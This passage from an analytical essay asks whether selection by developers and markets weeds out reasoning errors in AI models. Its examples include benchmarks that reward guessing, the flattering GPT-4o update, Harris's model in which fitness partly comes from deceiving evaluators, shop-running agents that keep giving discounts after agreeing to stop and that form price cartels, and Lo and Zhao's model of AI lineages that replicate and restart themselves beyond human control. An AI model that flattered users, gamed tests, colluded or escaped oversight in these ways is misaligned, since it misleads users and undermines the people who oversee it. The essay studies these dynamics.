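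Their claim about replacement is an assertion about the market, which they haven't measured. It holds only if customers notice bad predictions and some competitor lacks the same shortcut. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a case where competition made a technology safer. Passengers care about safety, investigators study every crash, and the Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. A model's faulty inference about a contract attracts no such attention, and the customer may not discover it for years, if ever.

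Dittrich and Kinne also expect some training to reduce accuracy. They compare training on human ratings to domestication, because the model learns what generally pleases raters, which may differ from what stays true when circumstances change. They predict that models trained this way will do worse in unfamiliar conditions than models trained only to predict. If so, training on ratings reintroduces shortcuts that other parts of developer selection remove.

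### Marks for guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and co-authors argued in 2025 that this kind of grading rewards language models for guessing. If the test instead deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.2 − (0.8 × 3) = −2.2 on average, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

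In general, if a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

probability of being right > *k* / (*k* + 1)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer however unsure it is, but with a penalty of 3 it should answer only if it is at least 75 per cent sure.

The grading can also rank a model that knows less above one that knows more. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. One model knows 600 answers and guesses the other 400, with a 20 per cent chance of being right each time. Another knows 650 and admits that it doesn't know the rest. If each correct answer earns a point and wrong answers lose nothing, the first model scores about 680 and the second scores 650.

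| | Knows 600, guesses the rest | Knows 650, admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 680 | 650 |
| Wrong answers | 320 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 680 | 650 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −280 | 650 |

A developer who compares models using a score that doesn't penalise wrong answers will choose the model that knows less and gives 320 false answers. The developer will then probably train the next model with the same method that produced this guessing model.

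This grading isn't a shelter by the twin comparison, because it gives the flawed model an advantage rather than just protecting it. The errors it rewards are closer to the useful false beliefs that McKay and Dennett looked for, except that these errors benefit the model's place in the product line and harm people who believe its answers.

Guessing is also arguably not bad reasoning when a test has no penalty for wrong answers. A student who guesses on such a test has understood the rules, like the manager who builds a doomed factory because he expects a rescue. The habit becomes an error outside the test. A model that regularly states 20 per cent guesses to patients as fact will be wrong four times in five, which makes its forecasts systematically wrong in the sense that matters here.

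Changing one test may do little if a developer's other tests still reward guessing, depending on how the developer combines the results. Suppose a company runs ten tests and only one penalises wrong answers. The cautious model in the table beats the guesser by 93 percentage points on that test and trails by 3 on each of the other nine. If the company averages the scores equally, the cautious model wins. If it counts how many tests each model wins, the guesser wins nine to one.

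### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Human ratings can also reward errors, as they did with GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more flattering. It praised poor ideas and agreed with users who were plainly mistaken. After complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored an earlier version.

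OpenAI explained afterwards that it had begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version had done well in standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release.

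Agreeing with a user is often correct, but it becomes a reasoning error when the user's opinion changes the model's conclusion without adding any evidence. Suppose a user asks whether a café that loses 2 dollars on every cup could make up the loss by selling more coffee. The answer is no, and a model that says yes because the user seems keen has made an invalid inference. The user may well give it a thumbs-up anyway. If he then opens a second café, he bears the financial loss himself, long after giving the rating.

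In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth and others because they had built their work or daily habits around it. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

In April, users' ratings favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, but public criticism got it withdrawn sooner than market losses could have. In August, users' protests led the developer to restore GPT-4o, which it had meant to drop. The protests are weak evidence that people chose bad reasoning, because the restored model wasn't the April update and a person can miss a familiar voice without wanting to hear falsehoods from it. But whatever errors GPT-4o still had stayed in use for another half-year along with the traits that people valued, because selection acted on the whole model, as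 it does on the fast animal that misjudges snakes.

Boudry describes the pressure on AI to be obedient and helpful as domestication, and admits that it has made some systems sycophantic. He also argues that developers retrain models that seem to deceive people. OpenAI's April withdrawal fits that description, but the company acted after the release and because the sycophancy was conspicuous. A model that shifted its answers slightly towards each user's opinion would have drawn fewer complaints and earned nearly the same ratings.

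### When the answer key is wrong

Automatic tests avoid the raters' bias towards praise, but they have other faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and it passes if its changes satisfy automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed to solve. In at least 59.4 per cent of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

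These 138 problems are the ones that looked hard, so the rate in the rest of the set may be much lower. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set of 500. A programmer who solved all 500 correctly, without knowing the tests' specific requirements, could fail those 82 and score about 84 per cent.

Suppose a problem asks for a function that sorts customers by age, but the hidden test also requires a particular error message that the description never mentions. A model that reasons well writes a working function but fails because it words the message differently, while a model that remembers the original programmers' code from its training passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memory, or skill at guessing what testers want, more than better reasoning. Heylighen discusses the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle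 that the more people use a measure as a target, the less reliably it measures what they cared about.

A faulty test does more damage when it also determines which systems continue. Müller and colleagues discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own coding agents and tests the new versions. According to Boudry, success on SWE-bench and another set of coding problems largely determines which agents produce modified offspring. He rightly uses this to show that humans still set the criteria. But the agents also adapt to any mistakes in the tests over successive generations, with no person looking at each result.

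The 2026 audit is an example of selection working properly, because a developer checked its own benchmark, which natural selection cannot do, and announced that the benchmark had lost its value. But by then, the models chosen using that benchmark had already passed on whatever methods made them score well.

### Contradictions that scores don't reveal

When developers select models for right answers, they also limit some inconsistencies, at least on the kinds of question they test. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and then the same question in other words. It contradicts itself only if exactly one of its answers is wrong. If it errs on 3 per cent of questions in each wording, it can contradict itself on at most 6 per cent. At an error rate of 30 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent.

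The limit applies only where an answer key exists. A model may rank a red, a blue and a green stamp in any order without error, so no key can give the right ranking. The model does make an error if its preferences run in a circle, like the stamp collector's. To detect this, a tester has to ask for all three comparisons and look at them together. A model that chose at random each time would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. A tester can compare a model's rate with that figure, and repeat the questions in a different order to see whether the preferences are stable.

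Most ordinary tests include each question once and mark each answer separately, so a model can score highly even if its preferences depend on which option came first. Developers who choose models by such scores do not directly select for or against this flaw. It might still fade as a side effect of better reasoning, or it might persist for many generations while scores keep rising. High mathematics scores are poor evidence of whether it has faded, because mathematics tests don't measure preferences.

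Consistency tests can catch flattery without an answer key. For example, a tester can ask the model to mark the same essay twice, saying once that the user wrote it and once that the user's rival did. If the marks are 8 and 5 out of 10, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows what the essay deserves. A developer could make a model's release depend on such a test as easily as on a coding score. With enough pairs of essays, the test would detect even biases of a few per cent, which few users would notice.

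A model can pass a consistency test without reasoning soundly. One that gave every essay an 8 would be perfectly consistent and useless as a judge. Consistency tests and accuracy tests each catch errors the other misses, so a developer who wants to remove flawed reasoning needs both.

### Models that design their successors

AI systems already help design new ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models how selection would work if they did all the designing. Each program in the model proposes successors, with probabilities that depend on the program and that humans don't control. Humans decide only how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which Harris calls the program's fitness. Because designs change greatly in a single step and never return to an earlier form, he represents them as an endlessly branching tree.

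In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise over time. If every program designs only slightly worse successors, humans can only choose among bad options. In the long run, the outcome depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have 1.1, while another program and all its descendants have 1.2. After one round, the first line has 2 units of population for every 1.2 in the second. After seven rounds, the second line is ahead by about 3.58 to 3.54, and its lead keeps growing. A developer who picked the first program for its excellent score would have picked the one that designs worse successors.

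Harris finds that improvement is guaranteed if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies with the same fitness. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population ends up concentrated near the best reachable value. For example, suppose a program of fitness 2 turns 10 per cent of its offspring into locked copies, and all its other descendants have a fitness of 1. The locked copies make up 10 per cent of the population after one round and 98 per cent after ten.

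Locking preserves what people reward, along with any errors that don't affect the reward. If the best programs all have circular preferences and nobody tests for them, the theorem gives no reason to expect the flaw to disappear. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of programs can repeatedly be very unfit, even with locking.

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With locking and limited fitness, the population then moves towards the maximum of both. The early rounds can favour the less capable program. A program with 1.2 from capability and 0.4 from deception has a total fitness of 1.6, so it gains on an honest rival with 1.5 from capability alone. Its numbers relative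 to that rival double about every 11 rounds.

The same algebra covers flattery, confident guessing, or any other error that evaluators happen to reward, but it depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a program can't flatter well without reasoning worse, it may be impossible to maximize both, and the outcome depends on how evaluators weigh flattery against reasoning. Boudry and Friederich also raise a practical doubt about deception. It would have to build up over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The April update to GPT-4o supports their argument where the fault is obvious. The argument is weaker for slight biases, since developers can't select against biases they haven't measured.

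Harris suggests that developers could reduce the pressure towards deception by allocating computing power according to automatic tests instead of human judgement, though he acknowledges that programs might exploit weaknesses in the tests. Automatic tests can be flawed, as shown by the grading that rewards guesses and the coding tests that rejected correct solutions. His model leaves out much that real developers do, such as combining parts of several systems. In it, programs can't learn from one another, and people can't change their criteria in response to what they see.

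Real companies have a rough equivalent of the locked copy, because they can keep a model's old weights. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering update in days because it still had the previous version. But to go back, a developer has to recognise that the newer model is worse, and its only tests may be the ones the newer model passed.

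## How long a shelter lasts and what happens when it is withdrawn

A developer that can't tell a worse model from a better one may lose its customers to a competitor that can. Selection would then remove the flawed model by removing its provider. Defenders of the selection filter can use this possibility to argue that shelters only delay the outcome:

1. Every shelter costs its provider something.
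2. Providers compete with one another.
3. A provider that shelters costly errors loses to one that does not.
4. Therefore the errors disappear in the end.

This sometimes happens. For example, foreign competition made Japan's troubled carmakers too expensive to keep rescuing. But each step of the argument has exceptions.

### Selection among providers

A shelter usually costs something, but the dependant may bring in more than the shelter costs. Suppose a law firm uses an AI model that misreads one contract in 50, and pays a clerk 2 dollars per contract to catch the mistakes. If the model saves 30 dollars of a lawyer's time on each contract, a rival that doesn't use such a model pays 28 dollars more per contract, so competition favours the firm with the shelter. A firm with an equally cheap model that never misread a contract could beat it, but only by the 2 dollars per contract that the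 clerk costs.

Some providers of shelter are themselves sheltered from competition, as Japan's banks were by the government's guarantee of their deposits. A chain like this ends only when someone in it refuses to pay or runs out of money, which may take decades.

Rivals may also share the same sheltered error, as the football teams did when they all kicked too often. AI developers' models may likewise share errors that are common in the text they are all trained on. If every developer pays people to catch the same invalid inference, the cost raises all their prices without putting any of them at a disadvantage.

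Even where the argument holds, the end of the shelter may be a long way off. Suppose two delivery companies start at the same size, and one pays staff to make up for a routing error that the other has fixed. If this slows its growth by half a percentage point a year, its rival will take about 139 years to become twice its size. Both companies will probably have replaced their routing software many times by then. The argument is more convincing when the shelter costs the provider a large share of its income and a rival has already fixed the error.

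### Dependants that prosper

A sheep that doesn't run from wolves would soon die in the wild, but a farmer's fences and dogs keep it nearly as safe as a warier sheep. The farmer pays for this protection because the wool and meat are worth more than it costs. Farmers have competed for thousands of years, and those with warier sheep have not driven the others out of business. Competition may favour calm sheep, because they are easier to handle.

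Farm animals have multiplied under this arrangement. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together, and that humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The total for wild mammals more than halved over the same period, Daily Maverick (2025) reports.

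Press accounts of the study disagree about the current ratio. Daily Maverick says that humans and livestock together outweigh wild mammals by about ten to one, while Nautilus gives the same ratio for domesticated animals alone. An earlier estimate, reported by the Wildlife Society, supports Nautilus's version. It put livestock at about 630 million tons, 30 times the weight of wild land mammals and 15 times that of wild marine mammals, which implies about 63 million tons of wild mammals in all, a tenth of the livestock. Among birds, poultry make up 71 per cent of the total weight, according to Our World in Data, though estimates of wild bird numbers vary a lot.

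These figures measure the quantity of animals, not their welfare. Most farm animals die young, at a time the farmer chooses. But the selection argument concerns which lineages continue, and by that standard cattle have done far better than their wild ancestor, the aurochs, which died out in 1627.

An agent that people shelter succeeds only as long as they want what it provides. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors had taken over their work. The animals' reasoning had not become any worse. Similarly, a cheaper AI model can replace an existing one that makes no more mistakes than it used to.

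### Birds that had no predators

Many birds on islands without cats, rats or snakes lost the ability to fly, and some lost their fear of ground predators. Flight takes a lot of energy, so losing it may have been an advantage, just as a bacterium benefits when it stops making an amino acid that its neighbours leak. Failing to recognise a cat as dangerous is closer to a reasoning error. An island isn't strictly a shelter, since nobody else absorbs the consequences of the birds' mistakes, but a predator's arrival leaves the birds exposed, as the end of a shelter would.

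The last population of Lyall's wren, a tiny flightless bird, lived on Stephens Island in New Zealand. Cats reached the island in 1894, around the time that lighthouse keepers moved in, and the wren was extinct within a few years. The moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, lasted up to two centuries after people settled there around 1300 and began to hunt them. On Guam, a tree-climbing snake that arrived around the end of the Second World War had eliminated most of the native forest birds by the late 1980s, even though most of them could fly.

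No flightless bird could regain flight through evolution in that time, but some birds could learn to recognize new predators. Biologists have taught New Zealand robins that had never met a stoat to treat one as dangerous after a single lesson. In the wild, a bird may not survive its first encounter with a stoat. Flightlessness did not doom every species, however. The weka, a flightless and rather aggressive bird, still lives alongside introduced predators in parts of New Zealand.

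Other species survived because people gave them a new shelter. The kakapo, a heavy flightless parrot, was down to 51 known birds in 1995. Rangers moved the survivors to islands that they keep free of predators, and the population has since passed 200. The birds have not become any better at dealing with predators. A kakapo still tends to freeze when threatened, which is a poor defence against an animal that hunts by smell.

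### State firms after central planning

East Germany's factories lost their protection almost overnight in July 1990, when the country adopted the West German mark and its firms had to compete with Western ones. By the end of the year industrial output had fallen to about half its 1989 level. A government agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over about 12,000 firms and by the end of 1994 had sold or closed nearly all of them, closing roughly three in ten. The agency ran up a deficit of more than 200 billion marks, so taxpayers were still paying for the firms while it decided which would survive.

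This collapse is weak evidence about the managers' reasoning. The currency union converted wages at one to one, and wages then rose quickly, so even a well-planned factory could have failed. The factories had also been making what the planners ordered, so a manager who produced 10,000 unwanted cars on time had correctly followed a mistaken order.

Poland cut subsidies, freed most prices and opened its borders to trade in January 1990, without first privatising its large firms. Many of them survived the next few years under state ownership by laying off workers, selling spare equipment and looking for new customers. Like the Minnesota iron mines, they had room to reduce costs and enough time to do so.

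In Russia, the shelter mostly changed form when the government reduced official subsidies in the early 1990s. Many firms stopped paying their taxes, suppliers and workers, but the gas and electricity companies kept supplying them. By 1998 barter accounted for about half of industrial sales. Managers who had expected others to cover their losses were right, though those others now included employees owed months of wages.

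Some firms closed, others changed how they operated, and others found a less visible provider of shelter, so a count of closures would miss much of what happened in these countries. To say that a firm survived without shelter, one would have to check whether it had stopped paying anyone.

### AI agents with their own money

Since 2025, several companies have set up AI agents with their own budgets. These agents can run out of money, so they might seem to have no shelter.

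| Agents | Starting money | Result | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Anthropic's office shop, first phase | Real | Lost money | Sponsors |
| Claude in the same shop, second phase | Real | Weeks at a loss became rare | Sponsors |
| Models in Vending-Bench 2 | $500, simulated | Best average balance after a year was $15,515 | Nobody |
| Three models running 15 online businesses | $1,000 each, real | All 15 lost money in 77 hours | Sponsor |
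| Six models trading cryptocurrency | $10,000 each, real | Four lost money | Sponsor |

In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers by text message. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

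Claudius made mistakes that a competent shopkeeper would have avoided. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for 15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and it lost the most money by buying many of them and selling them for less than it paid. It charged 3 dollars for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one free, and kept charging that after a customer pointed this out.

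Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. At that discount, an item that costs 10 dollars and is listed at 12 sells for 9. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes. Despite its losses and the employee's objection, it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the sponsors installed newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They also showed the agent what it had paid for each item and made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts this research requirement among the most effective changes. The shop improved because its sponsors, rather than bankruptcy, eliminated the old model and some of its errors.

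The sponsors also added a second AI agent as chief executive, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic says it had many of the same blind spots, so it was poorly placed to correct the errors that came from them.

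People still had to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered someone 10 dollars an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an agent that started with 1,000 dollars ordered a PlayStation, wine and a live fish and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

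Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training its models to be helpful. If so, they may be hard to remove by letting shops fail, because helpfulness is a large part of what customers pay for when they use Claude elsewhere, and that income far exceeds anything an office shop could lose.

Vending-Bench 2 tests how models run a simulated vending machine business over a year, in which suppliers may cheat and deliveries may fail. Each model's score is its bank balance averaged across five runs. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* listed GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance.

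Trusting suppliers too much was one expensive error. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business, and that it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Newer models usually do better, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 earned less than the older Opus 4.7. Developers consider many things besides success in this simulation, so they can still release a model that does worse at it.

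When models compete at the same location, some try to create their own shelter by fixing prices. In Andon Labs' internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. Cartel members can pass the cost of bad purchasing on to customers, but any member can break the agreement. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

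The simulation also charges agents for the tokens, or word fragments, they produce. The rate is 100 dollars per million tokens, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. An agent that wrote 5 million tokens before selling anything would use up its starting balance. This penalises long, useless reasoning inside the simulation, but the people running the test pay the real computing bill.

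In late 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real online businesses, with no human help allowed (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Astra came first with an average loss of 89 dollars and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, that made two sales and lost 503 dollars. At that rate its 1,000 dollars would have lasted about six days, compared with about five weeks at Astra's average rate.

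The result is weak evidence of whether these agents could run a business, because most new businesses spend money before they earn any. The ranking also favoured caution over judgement, since an agent that left its money in the bank for 77 hours would have beaten all three.

In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran a contest in which six AI models traded cryptocurrency derivatives. GPT-5 lost more than half its money in under three weeks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro traded so often that it lost a large part of its account to fees. Each model had only one account and the contest was short, so luck could explain much of the ranking. Developers have since released better models than any of the six.

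Sponsors often have reasons to tolerate losses. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month for a shop in San Francisco, then gave an agent called Luna 100,000 dollars and a corporate card to run it. Without sales, the money would cover about 13 months of rent. A failure can be as useful to the founders as a profit, because they want to find out what the agent can't handle and aren't chasing retail margins (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026).

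The founders' remark that they are "quite sure" AI will be able to manage is a forecast from people whose company tests AI managers. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) refers to the first two weeks of a Stockholm café for which Andon Labs had signed the lease, too short a period to show whether the café will cover its costs. Andon Labs was more careful in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which labels the 14,000 dollars taken by the company's seven vending machines "total sales (not profits)".

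To test an agent without this shelter, a sponsor would have to commit in advance not to add money or correct the agent's decisions, and to let the business go bankrupt. Even then, the model would survive the bankruptcy. If Luna's shop failed, Anthropic could keep selling the same version of Claude to other customers.

### When people no longer control the copying

People can still switch all of these agents off. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how selection would act if people no longer decided which systems get copied, as in the ecosystem scenario. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that this is still some way off, but he agrees that AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Lo and Zhao's model is about whether AI systems help people, not whether they reason well, but it is relevant here because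 the systems depend on people to restart them after failures.

The individuals in the model are copies of AI systems, and copies from the same model family form a lineage. One cycle of training and deployment takes between three months and a year. In each cycle, a copy either helps people, which takes a share *c* of the resources it could have used to replicate, or uses all of them to replicate. Lineages differ in the proportion of their copies that help, and they pass this proportion on.

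In each cycle, there is a probability *p* that a failure hits every copy at once, for example because they share infrastructure. People then restart each copy with probability *s* if it helped and 1 − *s* if it didn't. A lineage may also be able to restart copies itself, and *a* is its capacity to do this as a fraction of people's capacity.

A lineage that never helps grows fastest in ordinary cycles. But if it can't restart itself and people judge perfectly, the first shared failure wipes it out. Helping therefore works like insurance. If people offer no reward other than restarts, the share of helpful copies that gives the fastest long-run growth is

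best share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

with anything below zero counted as zero and anything above one counted as one. The formula applies when people judge better than chance. The table shows some results for *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10.

| How often people judge correctly, *s* | Lineage's own restart capacity, *a* | Best share of helpful copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
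| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0% |

With these numbers, helpfulness disappears once a lineage can restart itself a little more than half as well as people can. A lineage can reach that point by investing in its own repairs, or just by growing if people can restart only a fixed number of copies, since each copy's chance of help then falls.

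Lo and Zhao apply selection to people as well, and find that a careful provider can lose to a careless one. Checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, so if everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, people who skip the checks do better than those who make them, and the careful ones disappear. Defenders of the selection filter expect the opposite. However, the model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated. For example, a government could tax everyone to pay for the checks.

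Suppose people produce helpful systems by controlling which ones get copied, and then lose that control. Selection then moves the population towards the best share in the formula, whatever the share was before. If the best share is zero, the least helpful lineage still present takes over.

Helpfulness can decline quickly or slowly. If people restart copies without regard to their behaviour and helping uses 5 per cent of resources, a fully helpful lineage shrinks to about 8 per cent of its original size relative to an unhelpful one in 50 cycles, or about one human generation. The decline is much slower if people still favour helpful systems when they restart them. In three simulated cases of this kind, the helpful share averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation, so anyone watching for the first few decades might conclude that helpfulness had survived. But the share was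 falling towards a final level of between 20 and 48 per cent, and it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come within five percentage points of that level.

In this model, AI systems that can't restart themselves at all can't drive humanity to extinction, because fewer people means fewer restarts. The fates of the two populations are then linked, like those of a planthopper and its bacteria. If the systems can sustain themselves, chance may decide the outcome. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for humanity to keep growing.

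These figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how often a failure would hit every copy of an AI system, or how much helping people would slow its replication. When Lo and Zhao drew values at random from ranges they considered illustrative, selection favoured AI systems helpful enough for humans to survive in only 2.4 per cent of draws. When they made four of the ranges more favourable at once, the figure was 99.7 per cent.

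The growth arithmetic in Lo and Zhao's model can be extended to reasoning errors, although they don't apply it that way themselves. If an inherited error wastes 5 per cent of a lineage's resources in every cycle, then after 50 cycles the lineage will be about 8 per cent of the size of an otherwise identical one without the error. If the error wastes only 0.1 per cent, the lineage will still be 95 per cent of the size.

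While people control the copying of AI models, a model that habitually gives wrong medical advice can lose customers or be withdrawn by its developer. Once people no longer control the copying, an error like this, which harms only people, might not affect the lineage's replication. It would do so only if the systems giving the advice still needed people to restart them and people refused.
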